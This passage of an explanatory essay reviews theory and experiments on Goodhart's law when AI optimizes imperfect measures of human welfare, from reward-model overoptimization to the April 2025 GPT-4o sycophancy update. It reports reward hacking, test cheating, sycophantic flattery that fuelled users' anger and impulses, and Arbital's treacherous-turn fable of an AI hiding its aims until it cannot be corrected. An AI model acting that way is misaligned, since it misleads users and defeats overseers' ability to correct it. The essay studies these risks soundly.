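They then tested whether real reward models, which supply the score in this kind of training, have heavy tails. They used two open models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, and only Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for inputs with extreme scores but found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time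 would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

That is mildly good news, but both models were small, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Gao and colleagues had also measured a decline in true quality when they optimized hard against reward models, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent.

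### When the error depends on the outcome

Independence is a stronger assumption than it looks. Thomas and Kwa observe that under independence, selecting on W never gives a worse result than choosing at random. A model that assumes independence therefore cannot represent the outcome people fear, in which an AI that cares about them leaves them worse off than an indifferent one would have.

Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that light-tailed errors aren't enough to ensure that V keeps rising under selection. V follows a standard bell curve. When V is between −1 and 1, the error follows a bell curve with a variance of 4, and otherwise there is no error. If the same error applied everywhere, V would rise forever under selection. Here it doesn't, even though the measure is perfectly accurate about all the best options, because a high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre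 option with a large error than from an excellent option. Among options that score 6 or more, the mediocre ones outnumber the excellent ones by over a million to one.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit of V as zero, which would mean that selection gains nothing. A direct calculation gives 1, because among the options with errors, those with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. Their point still holds, since V stops rising however hard one selects. If the errors occur only when V is between −1 and 0, the limit is zero. If they occur only when V is between −2 and −1, selection drives V to −1, well below what a random choice would give. In all these cases the error is light-tailed and averages zero for every value of V, but the limit changes with the values of V at which large errors occur.

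El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more extreme version. They assume the error has the same average and variance for every V, but a heavier tail when V is worse. Selecting on W then drives V toward minus infinity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to drop the independence assumption, and report that dependence makes no difference to the kind of Goodhart effect when V and the error are both light-tailed. What they prove is narrower. V and X have to follow a joint bell curve, which rules out the counterexample above, and V has to vary more than the error does. This second condition is doing a lot of work. In their formula, the average V of the selected options grows in proportion to

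(var(V) + cov(V, X)) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2 cov(V, X)).

If V has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, this comes to −0.25. People then lose a quarter of a point of V for each extra point of W. This happens without heavy tails, and there is no turning point because the harm starts immediately.

Their other case pairs a light-tailed V with a heavy-tailed error X that tends to be large when V is small. Selection drives V to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail of X is lighter, because a large error of a given size is then stronger evidence of a low V. So when V and X depend on each other, a lighter-tailed error can do more harm, contrary to the usual advice to worry about heavy tails.

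A review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes the same objection with an example that applies directly to human welfare. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy humans, but they no longer do in a world with many more inanimate facsimiles of humans than actual humans, and strong selection for smiles leads straight to such a world. The reviewer considers this extremal Goodhart rather than noise, and thinks the same of a plan that manipulates whoever has to judge it.

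Dependence of this kind can also develop while an AI is at work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to want whatever it shows them. The measure used to choose among 100,000 candidate algorithms was based on an accurate picture of users' original tastes but too low an estimate of how easily those tastes would shift. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the candidate that scored highest on it scored 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate.

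### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) takes another approach, one that doesn't use probabilities. It describes the world as a list of features, such as health or freedom, and assumes that people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The AI's goal rewards only some of the features.

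Their first theorem is that if the AI can't improve its score any further, every feature its goal leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If one of them were higher, the AI could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on something that does count, and raise its score. This proves Russell's observation that optimization pushes neglected features to extremes, at least for goals and resource limits of this kind.

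That may or may not be a disaster, depending on how much people care about the neglected features. Under the second theorem, it must be one if resources meet a condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call compactness. This means that, for any chosen level of value, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or leaves value below that level. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this. Given that condition, optimizing any fixed goal that leaves something out eventually pushes V below any chosen level, provided the neglected feature can fall low enough. The converse also holds, so without the condition there is no such guarantee.

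The philosopher Sven Neth uses a small example to show what the proviso means. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and V is x + y. The resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither feature can go below 0, and the AI's goal includes only happiness. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), where V is 6. If the AI leaves beauty alone for as long as it can, V climbs to about 6.6 as the AI uses up the spare resources. From then on, the AI can increase happiness only by reducing beauty, and V falls, ending at 4.25 with no beauty left.

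If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, V rises from 4 to 4.25, and people are better off. But if beauty could fall to −10, the AI would lower it that far to gain 0.07 in happiness, and V would end near −5.7.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that the compactness condition is too weak because it guarantees harm only if some neglected feature can fall far enough, and too strong because it excludes any V that has a lowest value. He suggests replacing it with Actual Balance, which holds if some neglected feature is above its minimum today and every possible world where that feature is at its minimum would be worse than today's. Full optimization must then leave people worse off than they are now. Like the first theorem, this result describes where optimization ends but not how far away that end is.

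### Which assumptions fit a welfare term

Actual Balance looks like the easiest of these conditions for a welfare term to meet. People today have some freedom, some real friendships and a more or less accurate understanding of their own situation. Suppose W leaves out one of these, such as accurate understanding, and most people would prefer the present world to any world without it, however pleasant. Then an AI that fully optimized W would make things worse if it could increase W by sacrificing that feature. It probably could, because understanding one's situation accurately is sometimes upsetting. The argument does not cover an AI whose W includes everything people care about but gives some of it the wrong weight, because that AI need not drive anything to its minimum.

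The assumption that the errors are independent of V fits much worse. In the six-plan example, W is nearly right for the ordinary plans and far too high for the degenerate ones, so the errors are large where V is low. This would probably be roughly true for any strange standard of welfare, since the outcomes people would reject are the ones on which they and the AI disagree. Thomas and Kwa themselves mention the related problem that more heavily optimized plans tend to change the world more and to be harder to evaluate.

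It is less clear whether the errors would be heavy-tailed. If W and V both run from 0 to 100, neither has a heavy tail in the strict sense, and theorems about infinite limits apply only by analogy. But W might not have a ceiling. An AI that adds up contentment over all minds could multiply its score by a billion by building huge numbers of small contented minds, and if people see little value in those minds, nearly all of the increase is error. An AI that scored the average contentment of people now alive would have far less room for such error, though it could still raise its score by giving them all the drug.

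### Could anyone find the turning point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know when more optimization will start to do harm. The effect depends on the tail of the error between the measure and what people want. Nobody can express what people want in a formula, so the tail is unknowable. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimization, for example by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

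The table of invented numbers supports the first part of this. Someone who examined 100 random options from that distribution would find W an almost perfect guide to V. Only about one option in 560,000 has a W of 1.5 or more, where the average V has dropped to 0.75. If the error followed a bell curve instead, with the same correlation between W and V, a sample of 100 would look much the same, even though the error would have no such heavy tail. People therefore learn very little about a measure's tail from ordinary experience with it.

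Still, people can judge V without being able to write it down. They can compare options that an AI selected with 5 bits of optimization with others selected with 10, and say which they prefer. This finds the turning point only by going past it, which is fine in a laboratory. Neth recommends a similar approach for public policy and perhaps for AI, in which people keep optimizing until things get worse, then stop and look for a better measure. He notes that this depends on people noticing the decline and on the AI letting them switch it off. Neither is safe to assume once an AI controls most of the Earth, especially if its methods include making people content.

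Maier and colleagues also call the harmful kind of Goodhart's law a plausible default, arguing that the error can grow in any of the many directions that the measure leaves unconstrained. This is reasonable, but the theorems they cite cover only particular distributions, and if the tail is really unknowable, nobody can be confident that it is heavy. Their safety margin has a similar problem, since nobody can measure a margin from a point they can't locate. At most, developers could defend limiting optimization to the amount whose results people have already examined and liked.

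## What have experiments found when AI systems are optimized against imperfect measures?

To find the turning point in a laboratory, researchers need a way to score the true goal. Asking people is expensive because tracing a whole curve takes a huge number of judgements, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a second model instead. Many later experiments have copied their design.

### Gold and proxy reward models

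Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score corresponds to W, and the gold score to V.

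Both scores rose at first. With more optimization, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score levelled off and then fell. Simple formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes the curve bend down sooner. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

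The table applies the best-of-n formula to invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 4.4 | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at about 1,400 draws and is only 7% lower at 60,000, so it declines very gradually when someone optimizes by drawing more samples.

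Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment at n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimize, with β shrinking smoothly as the number of parameters grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

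Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of the language model that wrote the answers, one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started out better, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. This is some evidence that a more capable system doesn't automatically exploit a measure more, though the comparison covered only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its proxy deliberately.

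Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, so at any given KL divergence, the answers were no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that other training settings might change this.

### Which kind of Goodhart was it?

Gao and colleagues interpret the amount by which α falls short of the proxy score's slope as regressional Goodhart. They think β, which produces the eventual decline, is mostly extremal Goodhart. Their example is a proxy that learned from data in which longer answers were always better, so it keeps rewarding length after longer answers stop helping.

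Answer length could also lead to causal Goodhart if informative answers tend to be long, since an optimizer can add words without adding information. The researchers expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. They didn't expect any adversarial Goodhart and caution that their curves may not hold for systems capable of it.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but none of their experiments separated the kinds. They acknowledge that noise that isn't well behaved could also make the gold score fall. Whatever β represents, it is the more worrying term for human welfare because it is what makes the curve turn down.

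Developers can reduce β's effect by collecting fresh judgements as the model changes and training a new proxy on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula and some simplifying assumptions to derive that splitting reinforcement learning into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, but they did not test this. The method also requires the AI to accept corrections to its measure, and an AI that really valued W might not accept them.

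### Small simulated worlds

Gao and colleagues studied one kind of task. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested how common the rise and fall is elsewhere in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using many small artificial worlds. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some were branching trees, and others had up to 512 randomly connected states. For each world, they picked a true reward at random and made ten proxies by mixing it, in different proportions, with a second random reward. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

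The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how the proxies were made, and some were almost identical to the true reward, so it isn't an estimate of how often real measures fail. The experiments do show that the effect can occur without language models or learned rewards.

Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies make every policy a point in a polytope, a many-sided shape whose faces mark the limits of what is possible in the environment. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy earns more reward the farther it lies in that direction.

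Suppose an optimizer starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both increase. Eventually the optimizer runs into a face and slides along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That new direction may lower the true reward. Each further face changes its direction again and brings another chance of a decline. Similarly, in Neth's example of happiness and beauty, beauty suffers only once the AI has used up the spare resources.

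Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule, which requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimizer stops when the proxy reward it gains per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the rate it would get by moving straight in the proxy's direction. That threshold is 17% of the maximum rate if θ is 10 degrees, and 71% if θ is 45 degrees.

The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss comes from guarding against the worst case. The rule stops when further optimization would fail to increase one of the true rewards that θ allows, even though most of the others would still increase. It tended to lose less when the proxy was closer to the true reward.

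The rule also fails if θ is too small, and the outcome can then be as bad as with no rule. To apply the rule to human welfare, someone would have to set an upper bound on how far the AI's standard differs from people's, including in situations nobody has seen. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, which seems feasible for a grid of 196 squares but much less feasible for humanity's future.

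### Other shapes the curve can take

Theoretical work since 2025 suggests that a rise and then a fall in true reward is only one of several possible patterns. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied best-of-n and similar methods, which need no further training of the language model. They describe four ways the true reward may change as n grows: it may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

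They claim to prove that best-of-n never produces more than one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too strong. Suppose the average quality of answers is 0.2 for proxy scores in the bottom 30%, 0.7 from there to the 90th percentile, 0.2 from there to the 99.9th, and 0.7 in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n then raises quality from 0.50 to 0.56 at n = 2, lowers it to about 0.23 by n = 50, and brings it back to nearly 0.70 after several thousand draws. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a more careful version, in which the best-of-n curve can't turn more often than the curve of average quality against proxy score does. Someone who stops at the first decline may therefore miss a later improvement, though any improvement may be temporary.

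For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe selection as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls toward zero. The two leading scores draw level at roughly

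n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)),

where the spreads are standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, this happens at about 7 draws. If the spreads differ by only 0.25, it takes about 3,000. A small error in estimating the spread could therefore put the turning point hundreds of times too far away.

An AI's score for human welfare might well have this property. People would reject both famine, which presumably has a very low W, and permanent artificial bliss, which has a very high W. The outcomes they would welcome probably vary less in W.

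### Does the rise and fall still appear?

In best-of-n selection, the gold score can rise and then fall as n grows, though mostly when the proxy is weak. Khalaf and colleagues found this pattern in some of their experiments. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on the choices of a gold model, and in some runs they made a quarter of those choices wrong to imitate disagreement among human judges. The language model that wrote the answers was about 30 times larger than the proxies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports the rise and fall for ordinary best-of-n, but steady improvement for a more pessimistic way of selecting answers. The usual explanation, which *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also gives, is that a larger n finds more of the rare answers that the reward model badly overrates.

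Gui and colleagues provide the best evidence on stronger reward models, because they checked answers for correctness instead of relying on a gold model. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using a public collection with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the answers in the top eighth by score were at least as accurate as average. The six exceptions were all in writing computer programs.

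Only one combination clearly rose and then fell in accuracy, peaking at n = 2 and dropping by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others got worse as soon as there was any selection, and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of these three reward models had 340 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent the decline.

A Starling model with 7 billion parameters was another of the three. Kwa and colleagues had found that the scores from a Starling model of the same size mostly looked like a bell curve. That result may be less reassuring than it seemed, because the shape of the scores doesn't show whether the high-scoring answers are good. Across all 65 combinations, the spread of the scores predicted trouble poorly. A simple measure of how well each reward model ranked right answers above wrong ones predicted trouble nearly as well as directly checking the highest-scoring answers.

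Researchers can also use that direct check to set a limit on n. Gui and colleagues chose the limit on half of the data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 draws, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 points in the six problem cases and by less than 1 point on average over all 65. Unlike the stopping rule for simulated worlds, it restricted selection only where there was evidence of a problem, but setting it requires someone to know which answers are correct.

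A larger n might have revealed more failures. Best-of-32 is only 3.6 bits of optimization, compared with 14.4 bits for the 60,000 draws in the 2022 experiment. In the six-plan example, there is about a 70% chance that 32 draws would contain nothing more extreme than better education, work and company. Gui and colleagues also prove that no set of answers can rule out a decline at values of n larger than the number of answers in the set. They collected 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found no clear decline with four reward models that were given the full questions. One of the four did show a decline when it was given only the answers, but a change in how the researchers presented the text may partly explain this.

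### How much the judgements can support

Weak proxies have often been trained on too few comparisons. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 draws. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

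In their mathematical model, the expected gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit, because the judgements don't contain enough information about which answers are best. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that ceiling by only about 40%.

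The law fit the experiments well, although a plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest proxies and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy. Aouad and colleagues did not use human judgements or train a language model against the proxies. Their law also describes only the height of the peak, not how steeply the true reward falls afterwards. Still, it suggests that when an AI is taught about human welfare by example, the amount of optimization the examples can support, measured in KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of their number.

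### Cheating on tests

In most of these experiments, a fixed procedure did the optimizing and the language model only wrote answers. A more capable system can look for ways to satisfy a scorer on its own. In June 2026 METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reported on the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored cheating, so the model must have cheated often enough to affect the result. This suggests that the gentle curves of 2022 may be a poor guide to systems that can work out how they are being scored, though METR was not testing optimization strength, and cheating on a test isn't evidence about a model's concern for people.

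### What stood in for the true goal

In most of these studies, the "true goal" was itself an imperfect reward model, called the gold model. Gao and colleagues note that their design omits any gap between the judgements people give and what they want. They also suspect that reward models resemble each other, in which case the gold model may share some of the proxy's errors, and its scores would not reveal them. Experiments with this design could therefore understate the damage. Gui and colleagues avoided the problem by using tasks with checkable answers, such as whether a program works, but these are much narrower questions than whether someone's life is going well.

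The range of options was also narrow. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the language model was already likely to write, and the simulated worlds had a few hundred states at most. No experiment has optimized human lives. In all of these studies, the standard of success stayed fixed and the optimizer could not affect it, whereas an AI in control of most of the Earth could change the people whose judgement defines V.

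## Can degenerate outcomes arise without intense optimization?

Limiting optimization protects people only if it takes a lot of optimization to harm them. That was true in most of the examples so far, but not in all of them. Some of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested led to worse answers as soon as there was any selection, and with certain kinds of error, V falls from the first step of optimizing W.

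People who say that an AI optimizes "hard" may mean that it searches a lot, that it has many options to search through, or that it ends up far from anything people wanted. Search effort, the set of options and the error in the target can each change independently.

### Search effort, options and target error

The table varies these in the six-plan example. Plans E (permanent stimulation of the pleasure centres) and F (replacing humans with contented minds) together make up 0.1% of the usual mix, which is the plans people would ordinarily consider, and half of the altered mix. Both mixes have nine Es for every F.

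| How the AI chooses | Plans it chooses from | Chance of E or F | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan at random | Usual mix | 0.1% | 65.7 |
| Highest W of 4 draws | Usual mix | 0.4% | 76.0 |
| Highest W of 10,000 draws | Usual mix | over 99.9% | 1.8 |
| Highest W of all | A, B and C only | 0% | 80.0 |
| One plan at random | Altered mix | 50% | 35.1 |
| Highest W of 4 draws, with a different W | Usual mix | 0.4% | 53.0 |

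The first three rows support worrying only about hard optimization. A little selection makes people better off, and E or F becomes the more likely result only after about 700 draws.

But an AI that can choose only among A, B and C will pick C, the plan people like best, however hard it optimizes. Hard optimization is therefore harmless if the options are ordinary enough and W ranks them correctly.

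Suppose a new technology makes it easy to alter minds, so that half the plans anyone considers are versions of E or F. An AI that picked a plan at random would produce a degenerate outcome half the time, and on average people would be worse off than if it had left them alone. Reaching E now takes 1 bit of optimization instead of 10. If someone had limited the AI to 5 bits because reaching E used to take 10, the AI would now pick F every time. This could happen without the AI becoming any smarter, since somebody else could have invented the technology.

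Stronger optimization would help here if the AI had the right target. An AI that chose the best of four draws according to V would end up with E or F only 6% of the time.

The plans an AI considers also depend on how it generates them. Arbital gives the example of an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough, but gets its suggestions from a routine meant to save disk space. The routine could favour an extreme plan for reasons unrelated to W. If permanent stimulation takes fewer lines to describe than a good school system, the routine might leave out the ordinary plans before the AI has compared any scores.

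The last row of the table is for an AI with a different target, which is mostly that people stay as they are. It gives A a score of 80, B 70 and C 50, with the other scores unchanged. Selecting the best of four draws now lowers the average V from 65.7 to 53.0, whereas selecting by the original W raises it to 76.0. The harm starts immediately but is limited, because nearly all the plans in the mix are ordinary, and the worst ordinary plan is to leave people alone.

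An AI with a wrong target can do much more damage if it keeps going. Suppose each plan is a modest change from the one before. The AI ends disease and poverty, improves education and work, introduces a mood drug, moves on to brain stimulation, and finally replaces people. At each stage it compares only the current arrangement with the next one, and moves if the next one has a higher W. With the original scores, W rises at every step, and the AI reaches F after five comparisons. V goes from 50 to 75 and 80, then drops to 55, 5 and 0. Moving in small steps affects how long this takes and where people have a chance to object, but the AI still ends at F.

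In total, this is strong optimization, because F is 13.3 bits from the usual mix however the AI got there. But each comparison involves only two options, so anyone watching for an intense search would never see one.

### When an AI's options grow

People will mostly have to judge an AI's care for them while it has few options. Arbital's *Context disaster* explains why this could mislead them, with a deliberately simple fable about an AI trained to make people smile. At first it can do this only by performing its tasks well, as in Bostrom's case of the project sponsor. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers tickling, so the programmers change its goal to rule that out. When it learns about heroin, it predicts that they would object and change its goal again, so it behaves reassuringly until nobody can stop it.

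The argument has a semi-formal version. Let V be zero if people never run the AI, so a positive V means the AI helped and a negative V means it did harm. At first the AI chooses from a narrow set of policies, and both the AI and its programmers expect the policy with the highest W to have a positive V. Later it chooses from a wider set, and the policy with the highest W has a negative V. In the six-plan example, where leaving people alone counts as zero, the plan with the highest W among A, B and C is worth +30 to people, and the plan with the highest W among all six is worth −50.

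This kind of context change can happen without deception, but it involves deception if the AI already expects its long-term plans to have a negative V while the programmers still expect a positive one. Arbital calls the deceptive case a treacherous turn. It can happen even if the AI sincerely cares about happiness as it understands it, because changing its goals would lead to less of that happiness.

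An obvious reply is to test the AI thoroughly in a constrained environment before releasing it, which John Danaher has called the "safety test objection". Arbital compares testing to drawing samples from a barrel. The samples support statistical conclusions about that barrel, but an AI with new powers is like a different barrel. People do generalize from one barrel to another all the time. For example, nobody expects the mass of an electron to change next year. Arbital therefore accepts that general doubts about induction are not enough, and gives specific reasons to expect the AI to behave differently, such as its wider choice of policies.

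Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same conclusion in the online companion to If Anyone Builds It. They argue that acting nicely 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% nice, and that its behaviour today is little evidence of what it would do with "an enormously wider option space".

However, the technology that makes brain stimulation possible might also cure dementia or slow ageing. If W rated those uses above permanent stimulation, an AI with more options would do more good. The argument from context change therefore depends on target error. It explains why people might fail to notice such an error, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

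### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how a modest change to a training target had bad effects within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered users but also tried to please them by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

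OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

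The tests before release did not stop the update. Evaluations on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. The user trials could show that the model pleased people, but they were a poor way to find out whether this was still good for them, partly because OpenAI judged the trials by measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which it had just started to reward.

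By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

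The problem here was mostly the optimization target. The model could still do little except write text, and the new signal was only one of several. But neither statement gives a figure for how much the update changed the model, so we can't conclude that the optimization was weak. Nobody has isolated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, either. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

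For most users the episode probably meant a few days of annoying or bad advice, but it may have been much worse for people in distress. The lawsuits over GPT-4o make far more serious claims, though about the model in general and not just this update. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The daughter died in July 2025, more than two months after OpenAI withdrew the update. By June 2026 OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in California, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). No court has yet decided these claims. If they are right, restoring the earlier version removed the most visible problem but left others in place.

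### Do people approve of answers that harm their autonomy?

A larger study suggests that the trouble with thumbs-up ratings extends beyond one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgements over to the AI, or act against their own values. This measure is closer to V than a rating is, because it compares people's beliefs and actions with the facts and their own values.

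Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average interaction.

When there were signs that harm had actually happened, people who had acted on the AI's words or moral judgements and seemed to regret it gave much lower ratings than average. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by the AI, and many regretted it at once. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average, and most of those in a similar group of about 50 went on believing them. Ratings are therefore useful as a warning only when people notice the harm.

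The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who come looking for agreement might also rate more generously. So the study shows that people approved of some conversations that put their autonomy at risk, but it doesn't show that the risky answers caused the approval.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether more optimization makes harmful answers more common. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit answers that take over people's judgements, sampled up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one that scored highest with a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of harmful answers. This is some evidence against the idea that light pressure on any imperfect measure does damage. It is only mildly reassuring,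 since selecting with the preference model did not reliably avoid harmful answers either, even on prompts written to elicit them.

### Governments that aim for happiness

Governments have less computing power than AI companies but a wider range of options. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, the economists Frey and Stutzer (2008) defend measuring happiness but argue that governments should not try to maximize it. Survey answers are fairly reliable at present, partly because little depends on them. Once policy depends on the answers, citizens have a reason to answer strategically, and governments have a reason to manipulate the index or replace it with a more flattering one.

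*Political economy of happiness* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) lists ways a government could manipulate a happiness index. It can hold its survey in spring or on Valentine's Day, or ask about people's well-being before it asks about politics. It can leave out prisoners, immigrants and the mentally ill, and send reminders only to the people it expects to be content. At the extreme, it could hand out a happiness pill, which Frey and Gallus compare to soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. It could also raise the index honestly, by reducing unemployment or improving schools.

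A civil servant could think of most of these tricks in an afternoon. Finding them takes very little search because the target has an obvious flaw. Most of them are examples of causal Goodhart, and the pill is the same mood drug as in plan D.

Frey and Stutzer also raise a problem that doesn't depend on manipulation, which is that people adapt to many misfortunes. In one study they cite, average life satisfaction fell after a moderate disability but had almost fully recovered two years later. Even an honest government that maximized reported satisfaction would therefore see little lasting gain in preventing such disabilities, although most people would much rather not be disabled. A court that followed the same principle might award less to accident victims who cope well.

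All this is mainly a prediction about what governments would do. In the precedents, governments manipulated other statistics, which does real harm, but they did not drug their populations. Frey and Stutzer describe governments removing the long-term unemployed from the unemployment figures, and several European countries using accounting tricks to meet the deficit limits for joining the monetary union. Frey and Gallus cite a press report that inflation in Argentina was close to 24% when the official figure was 9.7%, though they admit there is little research on how often governments falsify such data.

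### Would people still be able to correct it?

These cases show that a measure of welfare can diverge from what people value under fairly modest optimization pressure. They don't show that such pressure leads to anything like E or F. The damage stayed limited partly because the optimizers had limited options. A chatbot can flatter people but can't rewire their brains, and a democratic government has to deal with journalists, courts and an opposition. People also noticed what was happening and could act to limit the damage.

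People can notice a degenerate outcome only if they judge the result by something other than the measure being optimized. OpenAI's testers had an impression of the update that the numbers didn't capture, and OpenAI learned more from several days of public use. Frey and Gallus worry that if voters judge a government only by a happiness index, an opposition party will struggle to make a case against a government that has raised it. Frey and Stutzer would therefore keep several measures of well-being and use them to inform democratic debate.

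A far more capable AI could remove the second standard unintentionally. In the step-by-step version of the six plans, people have their best chance to object when the AI first proposes the mood drug, because they can still compare it with their current lives. Once they are taking it, their own reports count in the drug's favour. The people in Sharma and colleagues' data who gave high ratings to conversations that had misled them were already in a similar position, on a smaller scale.

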